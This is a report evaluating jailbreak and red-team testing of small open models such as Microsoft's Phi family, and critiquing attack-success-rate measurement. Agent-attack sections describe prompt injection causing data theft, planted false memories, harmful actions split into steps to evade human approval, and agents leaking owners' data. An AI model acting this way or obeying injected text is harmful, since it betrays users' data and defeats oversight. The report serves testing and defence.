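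On the automated jailbreak benchmark, the same model had a defect rate of 11.0%, similar to Phi-3's and well below the 17.4% of Mistral-Nemo, a competitor with 12 billion parameters. Someone who saw only that figure and the results for the well-known jailbreaks would have thought the model fairly robust. Microsoft doesn't report how many role-playing conversations the testers held or how often they succeeded, so their result can't be compared with the benchmark rate. But the testers did show that a patient person could get around the safety training in each language, which is a good reason to include manual conversations in a broad test.

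The automated tests also found a gap between Spanish and Chinese that isn't in the testers' summary. The testers judged the model's behaviour to be similar across the four languages, with slightly more refusals in English. But on XSafety, a public set of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-MoE refused 87.8% of the prompts in Spanish and only 65.9% in Chinese. Mistral-Nemo showed a similar gap, so the cause may lie partly in the Chinese prompts or in how GPT-4 judged the answers. Fewer refusals also don't necessarily mean more harm. When Microsoft asked Phi-3.5-MoE to continue harmful text, the defect rates were almost the same, at 0.7% for Chinese and 0.8% for Spanish. The gap on XSafety was still worth following up, and a few people typing prompts by hand could easily have missed it.

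### Phi-4 and later models

Microsoft kept the same general approach for Phi-4, a model of 14 billion parameters. Its jailbreak defect rate was 7.3%, against 11.1% for Phi-3-medium, which is the same size. Part of this apparent improvement could come from a change of judge. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* names GPT-4o as the simulated user and judge, while the Phi-3 paper names GPT-4. The older models' jailbreak rates are the same in both reports, so Microsoft probably copied them instead of running the old models again.

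When asked to continue a harmful text, Phi-4 wrote something with a harm score of at least 3 in 3.6% of cases. This was the highest rate in the comparison, up from 1.0% or less for each of the three Phi-3 models. A developer that tested only for jailbreaks would have missed this increase, which supports testing models in many situations.

The red team spent two weeks testing Phi-4. It found that the model behaved similarly to the Phi-3 family and showed several risky behaviours, which Microsoft then addressed with more training. It judged the model's defences against jailbreaks, encodings and multi-turn attacks to be strong. The team also tried a kind of attack missing from the Phi-3 tests, with a program called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG uses a model's weights to calculate a string of characters that makes a forbidden answer more likely when added to a request. The strings the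 team calculated on Phi-3-medium didn't work on Phi-4.

That result means less than it may appear to, because Phi-4's weights are public. An attacker can run GCG on Phi-4 itself instead of preparing the strings on a similar model and hoping they work on Phi-4 too, as someone might with a hidden model. The report contains no result for this more direct attack.

The next models, Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal, came out on 26 February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Empowering innovation* (2025). The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) may contain the best evidence for testing small models with jailbreaks before release. Microsoft used GPT-4o to simulate a hostile user seeking violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, then repeated the test with known jailbreaks placed before the simulated user's prompts.

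| Model | Defect rate without jailbreaks | Defect rate with known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 4% | 2.25% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.25% | 5.25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.25% | 14% |

The six models gave harmful answers at similar rates without jailbreaks, but with them Qwen-2.5-3B did so about eleven times as often as Phi-4-mini. XSTest wouldn't have revealed this difference either, since Qwen refused 92% of the test's unsafe prompts and Phi-4-mini refused 93.5%. A developer that tested only plain requests could have released either model with the same confidence.

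For both Phi-4 models, adding a jailbreak made harmful answers less common. Microsoft's explanation is that the models seem to detect the jailbreak and become more careful. That's plausible, but the low rates may then depend on the models recognising those particular jailbreaks. The test used known ones, and the models might not detect a new jailbreak that looks different. Testing harmless questions with the same jailbreak text in front would help show whether the models react to the wording or to the harm, but Microsoft reports refusals only for plain harmless prompts (20.8% for Phi-4-mini on XSTest).

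Phi-4-multimodal also accepts images and speech, so there was more to test. Microsoft made the audio training data by converting its written safety examples into speech, and says it didn't train the model against jailbreaks designed for audio. Human red-teamers found the model more likely to give undesirable answers when they manipulated the context or used persuasion. As with Phi-3.5, people could get such answers through conversation, although known jailbreaks rarely worked.

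One audio test shows why it matters to test the model alone. Microsoft asked Phi-4-multimodal to guess sensitive facts about a speaker from their voice, such as their religion or medical conditions. The model did so for 27% of the test prompts, but a standing instruction not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. A company that builds a product can add the instruction, but someone who downloads the model for private use can leave it out, in which case the 27% rate applies.

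Microsoft has disclosed much less about Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B, its model from March 2026. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) names some of the public safety datasets used in training and describes automated red teaming on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It gives only two results, defect rates of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images. Microsoft lists jailbreaks among the risks it tested, but neither this report nor the model card gives a separate jailbreak rate, a comparison with other models, or the share of harmless requests refused. Neither mentions the independent red team.

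That doesn't prove the red team wasn't involved, and the 1.4% may reflect a very safe model. But Microsoft doesn't describe the prompts behind that figure, so it can't be compared with the 3.75% for Phi-4-mini. The higher rate for images deserved more explanation, because Microsoft's own red team had already shown that instructions laid over a picture can get past a model that refuses the same request in text. Microsoft took a broader approach the year before with Phi-4-mini, combining several kinds of test to make up for the limits of each, according to the model card, which NVIDIA republishes.

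### What other developers disclose

When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, it looked at how other developers had estimated the harm their open models could do. The gpt-oss models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, so even the smaller one is slightly too large to count as small in this report. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the subject, states that developers of recent open models had relied on reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, and cites Google's report on Gemma and Meta's on Llama 3 as examples.

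OpenAI considers such tests useful but sees "one key flaw" in them: they examine only the version the developer releases. A determined attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing or to be better at something dangerous. Like the case for broad testing, this objection is based on the developer's loss of control over the model. It also applies to Microsoft, since the safety sections of its Phi reports describe no test in which Microsoft retrained a model to make it harmful.

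Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It used tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and hacking challenges. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained models still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. This kind of test measures the damage a skilled attacker could do with the model, which a jailbreak rate can't measure. A developer also needs jailbreak tests to find out how easily an ordinary user can talk the unaltered model into writing a scam letter.

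The OpenAI model card for gpt-oss also comes closer to a pass mark than anything Microsoft has published for Phi. OpenAI's framework defines "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. OpenAI reports that the standard gpt-oss-120b did not reach its indicative thresholds in any of these areas, and an internal advisory group concluded that the retrained versions did not reach "High" in the two areas OpenAI had tried to strengthen. Those thresholds cover only severe dangers, and OpenAI applied them to the 120-billion-parameter model. A smaller model with similar training would probably be less capable, so testing the larger one may be enough to rule out those dangers, but it can't replace a jailbreak test of the smaller one.

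## The case for testing the finished product

A jailbreak test of the bare model scores its answers, but whether an answer hurts anyone depends on how it is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare two uses of the same language model, as a creative writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patient records. An invented detail does no harm in a short story, but in a patient's summary it could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. A test of the bare model gives the same result for both uses.

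The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on what the model is connected to. In *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 talk at the BlueHat India security conference, Microsoft's red team described how a simple jailbreak could delete tables from a company's live database if Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was connected to it. The same jailbreak would have produced only text on a model with no connections.

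Bullwinkel and colleagues believe that no amount of training can make a model fully resistant, which would make the argument stronger still. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, there is a prompt long enough to draw it out. They advise developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text may write anything and will reveal any private information in that text. A company can still limit the damage, for instance by not letting its email assistant send messages without the user's approval, but it has to test the product to find out whether the limit holds.

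Jailbreak rates still matter under that assumption, because a jailbreak that takes a thousand tries costs an attacker more than one that works on the first try. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of security as making attacks cost more than they are worth.

The same red team also tested Phi-3 and Phi-3.5. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 models and applications. It treats model tests and product tests as complementary. It advises testers to look both for new weaknesses, typically in the model, and for familiar security flaws, typically in the software around it. It warns that a successful attack on a model may not work on the product, and that testers who look only at the model will miss flaws elsewhere.

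### Working back from the harm

While a broad test starts with a list of requests, product-level probing starts with an impact, meaning a harm that someone could suffer through that particular product. Bullwinkel and colleagues choose the impact by asking what the system can do and where people use it. The answers also let testers skip some tests, such as those that use encodings a small model may not understand.

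Testers of the email assistant built on a model of 4 billion parameters might choose the theft of a user's private messages as the impact. They list every way the messages could leave the mailbox: the assistant's tool for sending mail, a link in a summary, an error log, or an engineer's stolen password. For each route, they ask what would have to go wrong first. The assistant would forward old messages to a stranger only if something told it to, and a stranger can email it instructions. The testers write such an email and see how far it gets. If the filter catches it, they look for a gap in the filter. If the assistant asks the user for approval, they check whether she could tell from the request what she was approving.

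A route like this often combines several techniques, and none of them has to be sophisticated. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's weights, and sometimes better. Calculated attacks also need a lot of computing power.

When testers find a way in, they can give the company the steps for repeating it, which is enough to start on a fix. It's harder to know what to conclude when they find nothing. If a team spends two weeks trying to get into a mailbox and fails, the company knows only that this team didn't find a way in that time, whereas a clean result in a broad test can at least put an upper limit on the failure rate for similar prompts.

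Tori Westerhoff leads the red team's operations. In a 2025 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she said the team always looks for the failure that would affect people most, but customises the search to the product's access to systems and data "and also people's trust". An agent that can act on data needs a different test from one that can't. Trust also varies between products, since people may act on advice from a health assistant that they would question from a general chatbot.

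Tests of a finished product can look for failures unrelated to jailbreaks, as with Copilot Health, which Microsoft opened to some US users in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the product team worried that the assistant would rely on poor sources or fail to ask for facts that the user had left out. For example, a user might mention calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight, which together can point to a blood clot. A jailbreak dataset would be unlikely to include this question, because the user isn't attacking the model and the model has no reason to refuse. Microsoft had more than 250 licensed clinicians and members of the public evaluate the product, and also ran automated tests and red-teaming exercises.

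### A scheme for describing an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues record each finding under five headings. The **system** is the model or application under test. The **actor** is the person the testers imitate, either an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. **Tactics, techniques and procedures** describe the stages of the attack, the method used at each stage, and the exact steps for reproducing it. The **weakness** is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the **impact** is the harm that follows. One attack may exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts.

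The table applies the scheme to an application that used generative AI to process videos.

| Heading | The video application |
|---|---|
| System | An application that accepts and processes users' video files |
| Actor | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Find out which services the application uses, upload a specially made file, and read what comes back about internal resources |
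| Weakness | An outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, which let an outsider make the server send requests for him |
| Impact | Possible access to internal resources and to privileges that the user should not have |

The scheme lists impact last because it comes last in an attack, although the testers choose it first when they plan. The weakness heading helps identify who has to act. Here the application's engineers could fix the problem by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network, without changing the model. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams.

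### What a test of the bare model would have shown

In the video case, testing the bare model would not have revealed the flaw. The attacker didn't need a jailbreak, and the flaw would have remained even if the model had refused every harmful request. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a similar attack in which outside researchers reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Copilot by observing the lengths of the pieces of text the services sent. The services could prevent it only by sending the text more securely.

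Such flaws may be common in software that people build around open models. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in January 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that an audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Within the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or access keys.

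Bullwinkel and colleagues report a second operation, in which testers stole private user data from an application. The testers first used prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions the application had. They then hid instructions in material the application would read, which led it to write a script calling those functions. When the testers ran the script, it sent the data out of the system. They wrote the prompts by hand.

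A broad test of the bare model could have caught parts of this. Translated prompts might have shown that the model was easier to mislead in that language, and a tester can measure how readily a model follows instructions hidden in a document. But the individual steps would not have looked alarming, because a bare model has no internal functions to reveal and people want models to write short scripts. The theft required a system that could run the script and access private data.

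The red team also tested how chatbots respond to people in distress. Testers held long conversations while posing as someone who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or spoke of self-harm. Deciding which answers were acceptable took specialist knowledge, so the team has been writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well the chatbots did, but they record the weakness as improper safety training of the model.

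Here, testing the bare model could have revealed a good deal. Testers can hold the same conversations with a release candidate or run PyRIT's mental health scenario. They would have to add these tests deliberately, because in an ordinary jailbreak test the user wants a forbidden answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't seeking it. The finished product still needs its own test, because a lonely person may rely more on an app that remembers last week's conversation, and the company may have added a helpline number or a way to reach a human.

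The published cases support product testing less clearly than the general argument does. The paper contains five full case studies, and in four of them the team traced the weakness to the model. It blamed safety training in three and bias in the fourth, where testers had an image generator draw people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times per prompt and recorded their apparent gender. Only in the video case was the weakness in ordinary software. The team picked these cases to show a range of problems, so they can't show how often each cause occurs. But the team's claim that attacks on whole systems often work best, and its remark at BlueHat India that traditional security failures "are still top billing", both rest on its experience, and it has published no count of its findings by cause.

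A company that controls both the model and the product can test in layers. Microsoft did this with MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in late 2025. The team first tested the raw model, which produced some harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks. It then switched on filters for prompts and images, tested again, and added detectors for what still got through. Teams that put the model into applications such as Bing Image Creator added further safeguards suited to each one. With an open-weight model, different companies usually control the layers, and the developer can't make the others test theirs or add safeguards.

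### What testers have found in agents

Product testing has become more important as companies have given models tools. Microsoft's red team based its 2026 update on twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. Its testers most consistently got past human approval, the safeguard that requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. Sometimes they divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In several operations, an outside message led to something as serious as data theft, although the user had only started the agent.

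A bare model has no approval step to get past and no memory that lasts between conversations. Such memory was another frequent target, because one successful prompt injection could plant a false memory that affected the agent's later sessions. Microsoft warns that "model-level evaluation alone" will not reveal some of these failures. It uses only phrases like "very high frequency" to describe how often they occurred, so nobody can compare them with a jailbreak rate or tell whether agents improved over the year.

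Even testing one product at a time may be too narrow. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. In one test, a single message got an agent to give away its owner's private data and pass the message on to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It also triggered more than 100 language model calls at the owners' expense. The researchers report that they could not have reproduced this by testing the agents in isolation. The agents ran on GPT-4o and newer OpenAI models, and small models might behave differently.

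### Cost, repetition and reach

Product tests take a lot of skilled work. Microsoft's red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, and the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but most of those features and products probably didn't get their own operation. A three-person company that builds on a free model doesn't have a red team or 250 clinicians to do this work.

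Supporters reply that starting from the impact saves effort, because a writing assistant with no tools or private data needs much less testing than an agent with a mailbox. Software can also help. According to the BlueHat India talk, PyRIT saved nearly 160 hours of manual probing in one example, though its scorer often broke when the team tested for harmful content. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a free tool that uses PyRIT to test agents during development. SC Media's *Microsoft releases new AI red teaming tools for developers* reports Microsoft's own claim that RAMPART reduced a week of vulnerability testing to hours. That figure doesn't include the time people spend working out what to test.

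Some findings are also hard to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce and explain an ordinary security flaw, but when a prompt produces harmful content, they may not know why it worked or how likely it is to work again. RAMPART partly addresses this by letting engineers turn a finding into a test that software can rerun whenever they change the product, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026). In The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the red team's founder, describes PyRIT as a discovery tool for security researchers once a system exists, and RAMPART as a tool for the engineers still building it. Rerunning a test checks whether an old attack still works, but it can't repeat the search that found the attack, and another team with the same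 product might have found something else.

A test result also applies only to the configuration tested. The company may later switch to a new model, connect another tool or reword the standing instructions, and any of these changes can allow a jailbreak that failed during the test to work. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) criticises red teaming as "episodic and anticipatory", because it covers only the threats that people imagined at the design stage. The paper accepts that red teaming is necessary but argues that companies must also monitor applications in use. Monitoring is harder when an app runs a small model offline on a phone, so its maker has more reason to find problems before release.

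Testing is also limited by what the testers know. Microsoft concedes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) that many of the highest-risk failures require expertise in a subject, language or region that no single internal team can fully replicate. It has set up an alliance with 18 universities on six continents to help. Smaller companies could ask people who know the product's users, such as a nurse or a native speaker, to spend a day trying to make the product fail.

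For a developer about to publish a model's weights, the biggest drawback is that testing one product reveals little about the others that people will build. Some weaknesses do recur, such as an outdated FFmpeg, which is a problem wherever someone installs it. Westerhoff wants product teams to fix the pattern behind a finding as well as the single example. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of attacks on agents connected to imitation business software, provides some evidence from outside Microsoft that weaknesses recur. Its attacks exploit how agents handle text returned by their tools, which the paper describes as a general property of such agents rather than a flaw in one vendor's product.

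Another company that learns about a recurring weakness will know what to look for, but not whether an attack would succeed in its own product or what the attacker would gain, because that depends on the product's tools, permissions and users.

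## Whether attack success rates measure what they are taken to measure

A broad test of a bare model produces an attack success rate, which people then compare with other rates. A developer may claim that its new model is safer because the rate fell from 12% to 7%, or safer than a rival's because the rival scored 15%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often can't support such claims.

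Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attacker, making a certain kind of request, gets an answer that is actually harmful. Two rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same kind of chance. They find mismatched comparisons in well-known jailbreak studies, similar to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. The problem can come from the judge, the requests, the number of tries, or whether the attacks respond to the model's answers.

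### Errors by the judge

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers in a test and 2% of them, or 200, are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 180 harmful answers and 294 harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. About 62% of the flags are false, even though the judge classified about 97% of the answers correctly.

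If α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

When harmful answers are rare, the second term makes up most of the reported rate. If more training halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 4.7% to 3.9%, and it would still be 3% if training removed every harmful answer.

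A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α and recover the 2%, but the result is sensitive to errors in those rates. If she believed the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers when it really flagged 3%, she would get 3.1% instead of 2%. Even with 1,000 hand-labelled harmless answers, she could estimate the judge's 3% error rate only to within about one percentage point.

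Comparisons between models are least reliable when the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge can still report attack success rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it misses more harmful answers from the first and raises more false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which researchers' two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

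Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the choice of judge can change a ranking. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and scored every answer with two judges. The simple judge counted an answer as a success unless it contained a listed refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters. The main judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, labelled each answer by its content as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Harmful and partly harmful answers counted as successes.

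Under the simple judge, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest attack success rate of the seven models, at 40.8%. Under the content judge it had the second lowest, at 18.4%, and Mistral-7B had the highest, at 62.0%. Much of the difference in Llama-3.1-8B's rates arose because the simple judge checked for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, while the model often wrote its refusals with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 successes the simple judge counted for it were refusals, and removing them lowers its rate to 21.2%.

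In the same study, the content judge counted 62.3% of the answers to obfuscated prompts as successes, the highest rate of the five attack families. These prompts disguise requests with ciphers, look-alike characters or other languages. The judge labelled only about 25 of the 350 answers (7.1%) as harmful outright. The other successes, roughly 193, were only partly harmful, with heavy caveats or missing details. The 62.3% therefore depends on counting partial answers, a rule that Niloy and Rahaman chose after they had seen the judge's results.

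They call the figure provisional because they haven't checked the judge against human labels, and a non-expert who did a preliminary check found much less harm. The judge also saw only the first 500 characters of each answer. The judge, Phi-4, was one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models can favour their own output when judging.

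Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger disagreement. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B, a larger model. Qwen3-30B followed written instructions to check whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table gives the average success rates for three of the attacks.

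| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| A story nested inside other stories | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the strongest of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the weakest under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers that the classifier's procedure had selected for Vicuna and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they are useless to a fraudster. The classifier was not uniformly more lenient than Qwen3-30B, since it counted none of the nested stories as successes.

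Qwen3-30B was probably right for translation, but nobody has systematically checked its verdicts against human labels. It also wrote the persuasive prompts whose results it later judged.

### Better judging

A panel of judges can remove many false alarms. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a panel when testing three of Anthropic's large closed models. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five models from five companies then judged each flagged answer, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that it was harmful. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged answers, depending on the attack and the target.

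The strictest panel member confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%, so the voting rule has a large effect on the measured success rate. For one of the tested models, the rate was 10.4% if a single vote was enough and 1.4% if the vote had to be unanimous. The panel also can't recover harmful answers that the first scorer missed, because it reviews only flagged answers.

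Franco read a sample of confirmed answers and found that about a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language before supplying what the attacker wanted. A judge that sees only the opening of such an answer, as could happen under the 500-character limit in Niloy and Rahaman's test, may well mark it as safe.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences with its own experiments, compared automated judges with human ones. The best automated judge used several language-model agents to assess each answer from different angles, and the overall attack success rate it measured was within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, was off by 8.3 points, and a single model asked for a yes or no was off by 11.7. But Llama Guard was 47 times faster than the group of agents, which matters to a developer with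 hundreds of thousands of answers to score.

A judge's overall rate can closely match the human rate and still hide errors, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If a judge misses ten harmful answers and wrongly flags ten harmless ones, its total equals the human total. A developer on a budget could run a cheap judge on every answer and have people label random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each kind of attack, which would have exposed the problem with curly apostrophes.

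### The choice of requests

The usefulness of a judge's verdict depends on the request being tested. If the request is harmless, a helpful reply isn't a safety failure, even if the judge counts it as a successful attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any disguise, and more than 80% in some categories. One request was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The list's compilers had also reported success rates above 80% for political requests, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy and judged one clearly prohibited, seven borderline, and two clearly allowed.

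The mix of requests affects the attack success rate even when all of them are harmful. If a model helps with 40% of fraud requests and 5% of weapons requests, its rate is 22.5% on a list split evenly between the two and 36.5% on a list that is nine-tenths fraud. A developer can avoid this by reporting a separate rate for each kind of harm, though each rate is then based on fewer requests.

Public lists can also be less varied than they look. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset that earlier researchers had selected to avoid near-duplicates, yet three of its 50 requests are for help breaking into government databases and three are for bomb-making instructions. If the 50 requests were independent, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The overlap makes the real margin wider.

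The remedy is mostly careful preparation. The developer can write down what counts as a violation, have people check every request against that definition, and run all the requests undisguised first. It should let outsiders see the list, but keep some requests private so that nobody can train on them. Xu and colleagues worried about such training because newer models did much better on HarmBench, the public collection of requests used in their tests. After two extra experiments, they concluded that exposure to HarmBench couldn't explain the whole improvement.

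### The attacker's budget

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison between two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The newer attack, which samples many answers under different randomness settings, had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, an older attack that uses the model's weights. But the newer attack got 392 answers to each request and succeeded if any of them was harmful, while GCG got a single answer. If each try had a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 independent tries would work 98% of the time.

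They then tested whether the randomness settings alone mattered. On a single try, the average success rate stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. With 49 tries per request, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Many requests that the model had almost always refused now had a small chance of success on each try, which made them more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

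Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests undisguised to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with high randomness, and 83% of the requests got at least one successful answer. In the earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most were below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best jailbreak worked better. Some of the requests were harmless, so the 83% overstates the danger, but the jailbreak methods were tested on the same requests.

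Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 requests that were more clearly harmful, all of which Llama 2-7B refused when asked once. They collected 100 answers to each request, without any disguise, at the default randomness of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Using Qwen3-30B to grade the answers, they found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers and informally put the figure at about 42%. For an open model, which anyone can query as often as they like, this may be more worrying than a clever disguise, because repeating a request takes no skill.

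Sampling more answers to each request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would count about 39.5% of requests as successful jailbreaks after 50 answers each, even if the model never produced anything harmful. This assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that looks accurate on single answers therefore needs another check when a test keeps only the most harmful answer to each request.

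Changing the limit on answers per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, repeated rewording succeeded on 64% of the requests and the nested story on 32%, but the rewording could use up to 25 answers per request and the story only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both at most five answers, the story succeeded on 66% and the rewording on 16%. They also cut the rewording from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

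They recommend giving the plain request as many tries as the attack gets. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests in 50 tries and the plain wording succeeds on 50% in as many tries, the attack adds only ten percentage points. They also suggest plotting the success rate against the number of tries, so readers can choose the number that matches the attacker they have in mind.

The number of tries is still an imperfect measure of effort. Xu and colleagues found that, on Llama-3-8B, the strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time but used about 444,000 tokens (pieces of text) and took 11 minutes per request. A fixed template that presents the request as a programming task succeeded 57.5% of the time, using about 890 tokens and taking 15 seconds. Someone with many requests might well prefer the template.

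### Static and adaptive attacks

Static attacks take few resources and are easy to repeat, so they make up much of the typical broad test. But developers can train against them, and a low success rate may then be weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who reads each refusal and tries something else.

Franco's results show how large the gap between static and adaptive attacks can be. On the two Anthropic models that faced both, six static disguises succeeded in 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts. An adaptive search using the "tree of attacks" method succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests. This search and a second adaptive method together caused 76% and 92% of the confirmed failures.

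Each static disguise counted as one attempt, and so did a whole adaptive search, but this difference doesn't explain the gap between the two rates. The first model had 80 static successes, and even if each had been on a different request, they would cover only about 1% of the 7,826 requests. Feedback isn't always necessary, though. On a third model, a single persuasive rewording did almost as well as the search.

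Adaptive attacks beat static ones less consistently on small models. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 97% of the time and a static attack that scrambles the text succeeded 19.5% of the time. But the static programming template succeeded more often (57.5%) than PAIR (37.0%), an adaptive attack in which another model keeps refining the prompt. A static test can therefore look reassuring just because it leaves out the one template that works.

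Adaptive tests are harder to compare over time. Franco used a newer attacking model in a later round of testing and warns that differences between the two rounds reflect the change of attacker as well as the targets. A developer might try to avoid this by saving the prompts that succeeded against one release candidate and replaying them on the next. But this makes the attack static, because the attacker cannot react to the new candidate's refusals. When Xu and colleagues sent prompts written for one model to others, those from the strongest adaptive attack kept less than half of their success rate on average. A new candidate could therefore look twice as safe just because the prompts were written for its predecessor.

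It makes sense to keep a fixed set of prompts to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, and to run a new adaptive attack on every candidate with the same attacking model, scorer and budget. When a better attacking model becomes available, the developer can run it on the older candidate too.

Xu and colleagues also recommend that testers report more than an attack's success rate: its cost, how well it transfers to other models, and its stability, meaning how consistent its results are when it is repeated. (An attack that always fails would count as perfectly stable, so stability is useful only alongside the success rate.) They found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. They also call for more tests with long conversations, and for shared benchmarks that researchers keep updating as new attacks appear.

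### One model, different figures

Microsoft's jailbreak defect rates for the three Phi-3 models were between 10.7% and 12.3%. If outsiders tested the same models and reported a rate two or three times as high, that would not necessarily mean that Microsoft had understated the risk or that the outsiders had exaggerated it.

Microsoft's rates of harmful answers come from conversations that GPT-4 simulated and scored, while outsiders may use different attacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), for example, covers plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and an adaptive attack. A model could give harmful answers in 11% of Microsoft's simulated conversations and to 30% of an outsider's attacks, and both figures would be correct. The outside result would contradict Microsoft's only if Microsoft had claimed that 11% of all jailbreaks work.

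The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 shows how ordinary such differences are.

| Test | Attacks | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* | Simulated hostile conversations | Any harm above zero on a scale of 0 to 7 | 13.0% |
| Niloy and Rahaman | 250 prompts, each sent once | A harmful or partly harmful answer | 17.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Average over 13 attack methods | An answer that fulfils the harmful request | 41.6% |

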